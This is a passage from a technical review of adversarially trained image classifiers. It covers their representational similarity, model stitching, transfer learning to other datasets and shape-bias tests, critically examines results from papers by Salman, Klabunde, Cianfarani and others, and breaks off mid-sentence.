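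A simple explanation is that a robust network's inverted image contains mostly robust features, many of which a standard network also uses, while a standard network's inverted image can match its target through non-robust features, faint patterns that a robust network ignores. The result gives some support to the feature purification theory, in which standard networks already contain most of the features that robust networks use. But a score of 0.509 is well below the 0.93 for two robust networks, so the standard network either lacks some robust features or mixes them with others. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon) found a similar overlap between the features of slightly robust networks and those of every standard network tested.

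Two models can have high shared invariance on typical inverted images but not on all of them. Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that the reference model represents like the original but the target model represents as differently as possible. On these images, the scores fell below 0.1 for every pair of models, including the two robust ones.

### A retest at five budgets

Klabunde and colleagues tested the universality claim on full ImageNet at ε = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. They used seven architectures, taking Salman models where available and training most of the missing ones with the same recipe. They also tested four architectures on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, at the same budgets, and seven on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to ε = 1. They compared the last layer before the classifier, always between two networks with the same training data and budget.

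| Training data | Similarity on ordinary images as ε rises | Similarity on inverted images as ε rises |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rises under all four measures | Rises |
| ImageNet100 | High overall, with a significant trend only in nearest-neighbour overlap | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | Lower overall, with a significant trend only in nearest-neighbour overlap | Rises |

The ImageNet trend is therefore not specific to CKA, though some of the other measures gave lower absolute similarity than Jones and colleagues had reported. Similarity on inverted images also rose on all three datasets. On ordinary images, the result depends on the dataset, which weakens any claim that robustness alone makes representations universal.

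The two exceptions may have different causes. On ImageNet100, similarity was already high, so it had little room to rise, and four architectures give only six pairs per budget. The CIFAR-10 networks may have been poorly trained, which could make them differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. At ε = 1 their clean accuracy ranged from 57.48% to 86.14%, and the ResNet-50 scored 71.34%, about ten points less than MadryLab's ResNet-50 at the same budget. A few of the ImageNet networks also look undertrained. DenseNet-161, for example, scored 60.12% at ε = 1 but 66.12% at ε = 3. The networks at ε = 3 have no obvious outliers, so the difference between ε = 0 and ε = 3 is more reliable than the exact trend between them.

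### Similar representations, different predictions

Strict universality would also require robust networks to give the same answers. Klabunde and colleagues measured agreement as the share of images to which two networks assign the same class, whether or not it is correct. On ordinary images, average agreement fell as ε rose from 0 to 3, and the networks' full sets of class probabilities showed no convergence either. On inverted images, agreement rose with ε.

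Part of the fall in agreement on ordinary images comes from lower accuracy. When two networks are both right they must agree, but when both are wrong they can choose different classes out of the remaining 999. The accuracies of two networks also set limits on how often they can agree:

```
highest possible agreement  =  1 − |p − q|
lowest possible agreement   =  p + q − 1
```

Here p and q are the two clean accuracies, and the second formula applies when they add up to more than 1. For ResNet-50 and VGG16, agreement must lie between 49.5% and 97.9% at ε = 0, and between 19.6% and 94.0% at ε = 3. The upper limit falls only slightly, so accuracy does not force agreement down. The lower limit falls much further, and Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement increased with ε relative to the possible range. They give this result little weight because the lower limit assumes, implausibly, that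 the networks' correct answers overlap as little as possible. Their results rule out near-identical predictions, but whether the networks' decisions grow less alike depends on the baseline.

One possible explanation is that the networks disagree on a group of images they represent differently, but the average similarity score obscures this difference. To check, Klabunde and colleagues split the images at ε = 3 by whether each pair of networks agreed on the prediction. CKA, Procrustes similarity and topology divergence all showed higher similarity for the images with conflicting predictions. Nearest-neighbour overlap was lower for these images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

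Researchers replaced the final linear classifier in each network trained at ε = 3, training the new one for 30 epochs on ordinary ImageNet images with everything else frozen. The new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. Instead, they agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers or standard networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

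Two networks can represent an image in the same way but label it differently. Suppose both give a photograph of a dog the value 0.1 along a direction that separates terriers from spaniels. If one classifier puts the boundary at 0 and the other at 0.2, they choose different breeds. If the value were 1, both would choose the same breed. A larger attack budget probably moves more images close to such boundaries, because it removes fine details that distinguish similar classes. Two robust networks can then represent images in nearly the same way and still disagree on labels more often than two standard networks would.

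CKA could also miss small differences between the representations, as the indoor feature example shows. But if these differences were the main cause of the disagreement, the new classifiers should have disagreed too. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers do not have enough time to converge. Earlier research found that layers near the input settle first, so the classifiers of different networks may receive similar representations only late in training.

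The training images may also matter. Each original classifier learned from images perturbed to fool its own network, whereas the new ones all learned from the same unperturbed images. Retraining removes this difference and also gives the classifiers more training time, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also covered only networks trained at ε = 3, so it does not show how much a new classifier would increase agreement between standard networks.

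### Layers within one network

CKA can also compare two layers of the same network. Cianfarani and colleagues compared every pair of layers this way in standard networks and in robust networks trained with L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. In the standard networks, the layers formed blocks in which they were similar to one another and unlike the rest. In the robust networks, these blocks almost disappeared, and even distant layers had similar representations.

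Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The blocks faded as the budget grew and eventually vanished. The researchers interpret this as a loss of relative capacity, because the task gets harder while the network stays the same size, so its layers specialise less. They add that narrowing a network has a similar effect to increasing its budget, but their experiment only weakly supports this. Blocks were marginally clearer in wider networks at small budgets, and at large budgets width made almost no difference, even when it changed by nearly a factor of ten. In the Salman models, by contrast, width had a large effect on clean accuracy.

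Adversarial training could also remove the blocks without making the layers less specialised. A few unusual images can dominate CKA, and they might create the blocks in a standard network. Adversarial training could then remove the blocks by changing how the network represents those images.

Most of these experiments used L∞ budgets, but Cianfarani and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with L2 attacks. The pattern of layer similarity between this network and an L∞ network closely resembled the pattern between two L∞ networks. This gives some reason to expect similar layer patterns in L2-trained ImageNet networks, though none of these studies repeated the full comparison on the Salman models.

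They also compared each layer's representations of clean and attacked images. In a standard network, the two stayed similar through the early layers (up to a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets), then became less similar until CKA was near zero at the end. In a robust network, they stayed similar until roughly the last ten layers. An attack on a standard network therefore seems to do most of its damage through a small initial change that grows layer by layer. The early-layer result calls for some caution, because early layers can also have high CKA between networks that behave very differently.

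During training on CIFAR-10, the first two of the network's three blocks of layers reached nearly their final representations within ten epochs. The later layers kept changing, and changed more when the attack budget was larger. They also showed signs of overfitting to details of the training images that did not help on new ones. If the same happens on ImageNet, the classifier has to learn from a representation that is still changing, as Klabunde and colleagues proposed.

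Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, extended the layer comparison to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. They used L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With both ordinary labels and contrastive training, adversarial training made distant layers more alike and brought the representations of clean and attacked images closer together. They describe this as convergence towards a universal set of representations. But a network can represent clean and attacked images alike without resembling any other network, so this result is weaker evidence for universality than a direct comparison between networks.

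Robust accuracy also does not reliably indicate how stable a representation is. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with three kinds of single-step attack at five budgets each. Networks trained on the attack they label L∞ lost the least accuracy when tested on their own training attack. But when all networks were tested on all three attacks, the L∞-trained networks' representations moved the furthest at the three largest budgets.

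Much of this reversal probably occurs because the attacks differed in strength. The attack labelled L∞ rescales the gradient so that only its largest entry changes a pixel by the full ε. At the same ε, it lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for an attack that changed every pixel by ε. The networks with the best robust accuracy were therefore tested against the weakest attack.

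### Similarity around a single image

Standard CKA describes how a network arranges thousands of different images. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data Manifolds*, adapted it to the immediate surroundings of one image. Their method, called frame CKA, has three steps:

1. Make 19 slight alterations to an image, such as a change in hue, a small rotation or a blur.
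2. For each alteration, record the direction in which a layer's activations move. The 19 directions form a frame.
3. Compute CKA between the frames of two layers, using the 19 directions in place of images.

Kvinge and colleagues applied this to the Salman ResNet-50s, which were trained on full ImageNet with L2 budgets. Layers of the ε = 3 network were more similar to layers of the ε = 5 network than layers of the ε = 0.1 network were. Kvinge and colleagues present this as support for Jones and colleagues' finding that networks with different architectures become more similar as robustness increases. But all the networks in this comparison have the same architecture, and 3 is much closer to 5 than 0.1 is. The result may show only that networks trained at similar budgets resemble each other.

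When measured with frame CKA, the layers of the ε = 5 network differed from one another more than those of a standard ResNet-50, which is the opposite of what Cianfarani and colleagues found. The experiments used different datasets and types of budget, but the scale of the comparison may matter more. A network could keep roughly the same arrangement of whole images from layer to layer while changing how it responds to a slight rotation or blur. Greater similarity between distant layers therefore depends on which changes to the image the measure covers, and is not a general property of robust networks.

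Kvinge and colleagues also tested how well different budgets preserve the directions in a frame. They used the stable rank:

```
stable rank  =  ( σ₁² + σ₂² + … )  /  σ₁²
```

The σ values measure the strength of the layer's response along perpendicular directions, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank is 19 if 19 responses are equally strong and perpendicular, and close to 1 if one response is much stronger than all the others. Across 40 ImageNet images, the stable rank for realistic alterations fell slightly as ε increased, mostly in early layers, while the stable rank for random noise generally rose.

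This is compatible with the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that robust training makes networks less sensitive to changes that natural images do not contain. The stable rank measures how evenly a network responds to different directions, not how strongly, so three responses of strength 0.01 have the same stable rank as three of strength 1. A robust network can therefore respond very weakly to noise while keeping the noise directions distinct.

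### Joining two networks

A similarity score does not show whether one network could actually use another's representation. Model stitching tests this directly:

1. Take the early layers of one network, called the front, and the later layers of another, called the end. Freeze the weights of both.
2. Insert one trainable layer between them. It applies the same linear map, plus a constant, at every position in the image.
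3. Train only this layer, usually to make the joined network classify correctly.
4. Compare the joined network's accuracy with that of the two original networks.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched together ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, some standard and some robust to L∞ attacks. Judged by clean accuracy, stitching worked at every layer and in every combination. The stitched networks scored between the two originals, or sometimes above them when both originals were robust.

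Robust accuracy depended much more on where the networks were joined. With a standard front and a robust end, it disappeared when the join was past the first few layers. With a robust front and a standard end, it remained only when the join was near the output. Even joining a robust network to itself reduced robustness in most positions and raised clean accuracy, because the added layer was trained on clean images. Low robust accuracy after ordinary stitching therefore does not prove that two representations are incompatible.

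To deal with this, Balogh and Jelasity also trained the added layer on attacked images. Two robust networks could then be joined with little loss of either kind of accuracy, but a robust and a standard network generally could not. The main exception was again a robust front joined to a standard end at one of the last layers. By that depth, both networks have already grouped images by class, so a simple linear map can match one set of groups to the other. The last few layers seem to function similarly in both kinds of network, and the differences that matter for robustness arise earlier.

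Earlier work found that stitching can also succeed between networks trained to use different visual cues for the same task, because the added layer only has to match groups of images and not the reasons for grouping them. To make the test stricter, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained the added layer on images inverted through the front network. These images keep what the front network responds to but can change much else. The joined network then has to reproduce the end network's own outputs, which it can do only if the end network responds to similar patterns. Testing still uses ordinary images.

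With this stricter method, robust and standard ResNet-18s were less alike than ordinary stitching had suggested. As with CKA, ordinary images had made the networks look too similar, because very different features can lead to the same answer on such images. The experiments used L∞ training on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of low-resolution ImageNet images.

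## Reusing the features on other datasets

Model stitching trains a linear layer to pass one network's representation on to another network. If that layer instead produces class scores for a new dataset, the method is called fixed-feature transfer, or linear probing:

1. Take a network trained on ImageNet and remove its final classifier.
2. Freeze all the remaining weights.
3. Add a new linear layer with random weights and one output for each class in the new dataset.
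4. Train only this layer on the new dataset, then measure accuracy on that dataset's test images.

Like the original classifier, the new layer does well only if the frozen network already separates the classes, so its accuracy tests the representation fairly directly. Full-network transfer, or fine-tuning, continues training every weight on the new dataset. This usually gives higher accuracy, but the extra training can also improve poor features, so the accuracy is weaker evidence about the original ones.

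Salman and colleagues used both methods on 12 datasets. For the fixed-feature method, they froze the weights, but the features still changed somewhat. A ResNet rescales each layer's activations using running averages of their mean and variance, and these averages kept adjusting to the new images.

### Twelve datasets at ten budgets

The table gives fixed-feature accuracy, in per cent, for the ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained on full ImageNet. The last column shows which of the ten L2 budgets gave the highest accuracy.

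| New dataset | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 | 1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 | 1 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 36.32 | 0.5 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.35 | 49.19 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 | 0.1 |
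| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.21 | 82.10 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 | 0.05 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 55.77 | 0.05 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 90.92 | 91.05 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 | 0.03 |
| DTD (textures) | 68.14 | 68.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 | 0.01 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69 | 53.45 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 46.84 | 0.01 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 83.85 | 0 |

Between ε = 0 and ε = 3, accuracy rises by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on CIFAR-100, even though the network's ImageNet accuracy falls by 13 points. All four architectures show large gains on both datasets. On Pets, however, accuracy is 8 points lower at ε = 3 than at ε = 0, and 14 points lower at ε = 5.

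The last column is less precise than it looks. On DTD, the ResNet-50s trained at ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.03 score 68.14%, 70.21% and 67.52%, although their budgets are almost the same. The paper also gives two CIFAR-100 scores for the standard ResNet-50, 57.94% and 55.57%. A budget's lead of less than two or three points may therefore be due to chance. The gains on the two CIFAR datasets are far too large to be due to chance. The peak for Aircraft is also fairly convincing, because ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 all do best at ε = 0.5 or 1.

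### Fine detail and the one-pixel argument

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how much the classes differ in their pixel values. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which one pixel determines the class. That pixel is 0 in one class and δ in the other, and every other pixel is 0. A standard network should transfer perfectly however small δ is, because the classes are still separable. A robust network has learned to give the same answer for every image within L2 distance ε of a given image. If δ is smaller than ε, images from the two classes are within that distance of each other, so the network is likely to treat them alike.

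The argument is not a proof, because adversarial training makes the network's ImageNet predictions stable, but a faint trace of the pixel could still survive in the representation, and the new linear layer could amplify it. The argument does explain why a large budget might harm performance more on Birdsnap, whose species can differ in small markings, than on a dataset of very different objects.

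Image size also matters. Salman and colleagues enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR images before passing them to the network. Enlarging an image to 256 × 256 turns each pixel into a block of about 64, so the L2 distance between two images grows roughly eightfold. A budget of 3 on the enlarged images is then comparable to about 0.4 on the originals, and even quite fine differences between CIFAR classes can exceed that budget.

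To test this idea, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer. Some of the ResNet-50 results with fixed features were:

| Dataset | Original images, ε = 0 | Original images, ε = 1 | Original images, ε = 3 | Shrunk images, ε = 0 | Shrunk images, ε = 1 | Shrunk images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.92 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 70.16 | 69.43 |
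| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 23.08 | 22.98 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 66.65 | 77.23 | 78.31 |
| Food | 65.49 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.16 | 46.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 79.63 | 92.89 | 94.81 |

After the images were shrunk to 32 × 32, the best budget for ResNet-50 was at least 1 on every dataset. Results on CIFAR-10 barely changed, as expected, because its images were already that size. The effect of a budget therefore depends strongly on how much detail the new images contain, not only on what they show.

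On the shrunken Pets images, the network trained at ε = 1 leads the standard network by 16 points. The one-pixel argument explains only part of this result, because removing the fine detail that gives a standard network its advantage should only make the two about equal. Shrinking the images lowers the standard network's accuracy by 37 points and the robust network's by 18. A likely reason is that enlarged images are blurry, unlike the sharp photographs in ImageNet, and the blur disturbs the standard network's features more.

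Fine-tuning supports this explanation. When all its weights were trained on the shrunk Pets images, the standard ResNet-50 reached 82.34%, close to the 83.72% of the network trained at ε = 1. Most of the 16-point gap therefore came from features that did not suit blurry images but that further training could correct. Salman and colleagues do not regard the shrinking test as conclusive. *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a Microsoft article about the same work, lists the effect of resizing among several "somewhat mysterious" properties.

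### A jump at a very small budget

Salman and colleagues' main claim is that robust networks match or beat standard ones at transfer. For each dataset, they compare the best standard network with the best robust network across all architectures and budgets. In the fixed-feature results of the conference version, they report that the robust network does better on 11 of the 12 datasets. All 12 robust scores match scores of WideResNet-50-4, the widest network, and nine come from budgets of 0.05 or less.

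The widest network's fixed-feature accuracy rises sharply between ε = 0 and ε = 0.01, from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10, from 57.68% to 72.88% on CIFAR-100 and from 45.45% to 50.72% on Birdsnap. Yet this budget amounts to less than a hundredth of a grey level per pixel value, and the network's ImageNet accuracy hardly changes. In the other three architectures, the same increase in ε never adds more than 2.6 points on any dataset, and in two of them it slightly lowers average accuracy.

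A difference in training seems the more likely explanation, though adversarial training at ε = 0.01 could have an unusually strong effect in very wide networks. The standard wide network's CIFAR-10 score is close to those of the other standard networks, but the wide networks trained at small budgets transfer much better than other architectures at the same budgets. Salman and colleagues write that they could train this architecture only on a coarser set of budgets, yet their tables give results for all ten. They may have trained some of the networks later, with slightly different settings. The jump also appears after fine-tuning, where CIFAR-100 accuracy rises from 85.99% to 88.70%, so it does not come only from how they fitted the linear layer. Training several wide networks at ε = 0 and ε = 0.01 with identical code would show which explanation is right.

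Leaving out the widest network shows how much the claim depends on it. The table gives the best robust score minus the best standard score, in percentage points, for the fixed-feature results.

| Dataset | Robust advantage, all four architectures | Robust advantage without the widest network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Cars | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Aircraft | 5.5 | 3.1 |
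| Food | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| SUN397 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Birdsnap | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| DTD | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pets | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Flowers | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Excluding the widest network, the best robust and standard networks are within a point of each other on seven datasets. This comparison still favours the robust networks, because the best one is picked from 27 candidates and the best standard one from only three. Salman and colleagues chose the best budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another. This protects against luck in training the new layer, but not in training the ImageNet network.

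The evidence for the CIFAR datasets is much stronger. Accuracy there rises over a wide range of budgets, and all six additional architectures did better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning from ε = 3 than from ε = 0, though they did worse on Pets. L∞ budgets give similar gains. With fixed features, a budget of 4/255 raises ResNet-50's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.16% to 93.35%. The results therefore support the narrower claim that robust features transfer much better to small images that have been enlarged, while on detailed photographs a small budget makes little difference and a large one usually lowers accuracy.

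Fine-tuning makes the differences smaller. In the main comparison, averaged over ten trials, the robust networks' advantage after fine-tuning was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.4 points on the other datasets. The benefit was also small for object detection, which requires a network to locate objects as well as name them. On COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, the standard detection score rose from 39.80 to 40.07 when the detector started from a robust ResNet-50. The 40.07 is the best result from three robust networks, so part of the gain may come from selection.

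### Width

Salman and colleagues also found that robust networks transfer better as they get wider, whereas standard networks level off or get worse. The finding about robust networks is well supported. At ε = 3, fixed-feature accuracy rises on all 12 datasets from ResNet-50 to WideResNet-50-2, and again to WideResNet-50-4. On Pets, it rises from 82.54% to 84.51% and then to 86.75%. The linear layer receives 2,048 features in each case, so the wider networks' features must contain more useful information.

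The standard networks' side of the contrast depends largely on WideResNet-50-4, the network behind the strange jump. Standard networks improve on 11 of the 12 datasets from ResNet-50 to WideResNet-50-2, and get worse on ten of the 12 only at the next step, to WideResNet-50-4. If the standard WideResNet-50-4 was trained differently from the robust networks, the contrast might mostly disappear. However, Salman and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra width made standard networks transfer worse.

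### Small datasets

People often reuse a network because they have few labelled images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues studied this case with four MadryLab ResNet-50s: a standard network, one trained at ε = 3 and two trained with L∞ budgets. They retrained the final layer and up to nine blocks of convolutional layers before it on six datasets of small images, which were enlarged. Retraining one or three blocks generally worked best. The table shows average test accuracy with three blocks.

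| Training images | SVHN, standard | SVHN, ε = 3 | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.50 | 37.90 | 48.49 | 51.89 |
| 400 | 37.30 | 61.97 | 66.84 | 71.65 |
| 1,600 | 62.14 | 77.84 | 79.74 | 83.76 |
| 6,400 | 82.63 | 90.46 | 87.28 | 90.91 |
| 25,600 | 92.24 | 94.36 | 93.93 | 94.92 |
| All | 95.33 | 96.02 | 95.36 | 95.86 |

Robust features help most when training images are scarce, and the advantage nearly disappears with the full dataset. On all of SVHN, a network trained from random weights reaches 96.53%, beating both the robust and the standard pretrained networks. A standard network can still do better on a small dataset. In Salman and colleagues' tests, the standard ResNet-50 outperformed the one trained at ε = 3 on both Flowers, which has only 2,040 training images, and Pets, which has 3,680. Those images are detailed photographs, which Utrera and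 colleagues did not test at full resolution. When they shrank photographs from Caltech-101 to 32 × 32, the robust network led by 83.7% to 79.1%.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had earlier found that a standard ImageNet network gave higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a robust one. Utrera and colleagues point out that the robust network in that study was trained with an L∞ budget, while theirs did better with an L2 budget. The choice of budget probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Salman and colleagues' L∞-trained networks also beat the standard ones on CIFAR. Differences in how each group trained and transferred its networks probably matter more.

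Utrera and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on images with random noise limited to an L2 length of 3. It transferred better than the standard network, but clearly less well than one trained on attacked images. Small random changes during training can therefore improve transfer alone, though Utrera and colleagues trained the noise network themselves and downloaded the standard one, so other training settings may also have differed. Training with one attack step per image improved transfer nearly as much as training with 20.

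To find out what the transferred networks had learned from, they used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a particular training image counted slightly more:

```
influence  =  −g₁ · H⁻¹g₂
```

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the training image and the test image with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image shared the test image's label in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. For a test image of a blue car, the robust network's most influential image was a similar blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck.

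The gap is much larger than the accuracy difference of about four points. It suggests that the robust network groups images by class more consistently, in a way that resembles how a person would judge visual similarity. However, the formula is reliable only near a well-behaved minimum of the loss, which deep networks rarely reach. H may also not have an inverse, so Utrera and colleagues used an approximate one.

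### Distance from ImageNet and reduced information

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) attributes the pattern to the distance between the old and new datasets. The paper compares fixed features from a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with those from a robust one trained at ε = 3. The robust network did better on five datasets of small images, most clearly on SVHN (76.90% against 50.46%). It did worse on six datasets of detailed photographs, including birds (35.91% against 53.58%) and dog breeds (66.25% against 88.39%). The robust network's advantage grew with a dataset's estimated distance from ImageNet.

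The robust network's worse result on dog breeds fits the theoretical expectation that a large budget blurs distinctions between similar classes. But the test overstates how well the standard network handles new data, because the dog photographs come from ImageNet. In these ImageNet experiments, the effect of a dataset's distance from ImageNet is also hard to separate from that of image size, since robust networks did better only on small images and worse only on large ones.

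Transfer between small-image datasets gives a cleaner comparison. Terzi and colleagues trained standard (ε = 0) and robust (ε = 1) ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100. The standard model did better on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs (80.18% against 74.47%), and the robust model did better on the house numbers in SVHN (70.61% against 55.60%). Utrera and colleagues' L∞ results show a similar pattern. With 3,200 training images, a budget of 4/255 beat 8/255 on CIFAR-100, but 8/255 was better on SVHN. Distance between datasets therefore seems to matter even when image size stays the same. It may also contribute to the results of the shrinking test, because shrinking a photograph makes it less like an ImageNet image.

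Terzi and colleagues' theoretical argument uses Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in one quantity alters the distribution of another. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how strongly the representation responds to changes along n perpendicular directions in pixel space, with λ₁ the largest. For a small ε, the change in the representation is about:

```
under the worst perturbation:   (ε²/2) × λ₁
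under random noise:             (ε²/2) × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)/n
```

Adversarial training therefore reduces the network's strongest response, while training on random noise reduces only the average across all directions. If a network had a response of 1,000 in one direction of a 224 × 224 colour image and none in the others, the average would be 0.007, so training on noise would hardly weaken that response. This is consistent with the results of Utrera and colleagues, who found a smaller benefit from random noise.

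The claim that a robust representation contains less information about the image seems to conflict with inversion, where a search reconstructs the image from that representation so well. Terzi and colleagues resolve this by counting only the information that survives small random changes to the weights, like those made by training. A robust network can keep details of the image that its own classifier barely uses, and a new linear layer can then use them for another task.

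They also argue that adversarial training reduces the information the weights store about the training dataset. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, their estimate of this information fell as ε increased. A network that fits its original dataset less closely should do worse on similar images and better on very different ones, which matches the transfer results. But the theory doesn't predict the best budget for a given dataset, and its formulas assume small perturbations, so they may not hold at a budget of 3.

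A large budget can also destroy useful details. When Terzi and colleagues inverted ResNet-18s trained at several budgets, an intermediate budget gave the best reconstructions. Networks trained at smaller budgets were not smooth enough for the search to work well, and at larger budgets details began to disappear.

### Robustness after transfer

Robustness can carry over with the features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found a strong correlation between networks' vulnerability to attack on ImageNet and their vulnerability after linear probing. For example, attacks tailored to each image reduced the accuracy of MoCoV3, a network trained without labels, by 54% on ImageNet and 56% after probing. Fine-tuning can weaken this link because it changes the features.

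Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested a different kind of robustness after fine-tuning. They started from the Salman ResNet-50s trained at ε = 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and fine-tuned them to detect objects in COCO and to label every pixel in ADE20K, a collection of scenes. They then added 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to the test images and measured the share of performance that each network lost:

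```
relative drop  =  1 − (average score on corrupted images / score on clean images)
```

As the budget increased, scores on clean images fell, but the relative drop also shrank. The network trained at ε = 0.1 therefore had the largest relative drop on both datasets, although it was the most resistant of the four to corrupted ImageNet images. Yamada and Otani concluded that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer to these tasks.

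The results support a weaker conclusion, that resistance to corruption on ImageNet does not predict resistance after fine-tuning. Models trained with larger attack budgets had a smaller relative drop in score, but a smaller drop does not always mean better performance on corrupted images. A detector that falls from 40 to 30 points loses 25% of its score and one that falls from 30 to 24 loses 20%, but the first still scores higher on corrupted images.

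Transfer studies from 2025 mostly aim to produce robust classifiers for the new dataset, so they continue adversarial training during transfer and use L∞ budgets. In the linear-probing ranking of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), networks that were already robust on ImageNet took the top eight places. Two of the eight were ResNet-50 entries, which ranked above larger and newer standard networks. Only the new linear layer was trained on attacked images, and that layer probably could not make up for fragile features in the network below it.

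Starting from a standard network is harder. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) fine-tuned six such networks on five small datasets and tested them at 4/255 and 8/255. Some combinations of network and dataset transferred poorly, worst of all a Swin transformer fine-tuned on Aircraft. To address this, the paper proposes starting with a small budget and raising it during fine-tuning, so that the network can adapt to the new task first. Zhao (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that fine-tuning with a fast one-step attack stayed stable at 4/255 and 8/255, whereas the same attack is much less stable when training starts from random weights.

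*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a theoretical result suggesting that adversarially trained models may remain less accurate on clean inputs than standard models, even with unlimited data. It studies simplified transformers that learn new tasks from examples without changing their weights. After adversarial training on many tasks with Gaussian classes, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robustness on new tasks from clean examples alone. A model with standard training cannot do this, however much data it receives.

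## Tests with altered images: shape, texture, fine detail and background

Transfer accuracy shows how useful a representation is on a new dataset, but not which visual properties make it useful. Researchers look for those properties by changing one aspect of an image, such as an object's texture or the background, and measuring how the network's predictions change. If accuracy falls when the background no longer fits the object, the network probably relied on the background.

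Tests with altered images give indirect evidence about representations, because they record only the network's final answer. A network may represent a property that its classifier hardly uses, and Klabunde and colleagues showed that replacing the classifier can change a network's answers without changing its representation. Changing only one property of an image is also hard. Blurring an object removes its texture but also softens its outline, and almost any alteration makes the image less like the training photographs.

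### Shape against texture

The best-known test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used style transfer, a method that repaints one image in the texture of another. The set has 1,280 images in 16 broad categories, such as cat, car and clock. To get one of these 16 answers from an ImageNet network, researchers average the probabilities of the detailed classes within each category and take the highest average. Then

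```
shape bias  =  shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)
```

Answers that match neither object do not count toward shape bias, so a network that gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 others has a shape bias of 75%.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested the Salman ResNet-50s trained on full ImageNet at ε = 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Shape bias rose with every increase in the budget and was stronger in the robust networks than in nearly all the other models in the 52-model comparison. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the test to all nine L2 budgets and to ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2, and found the same trend.

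Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, give figures for networks that they trained on full ImageNet at ε = 3:

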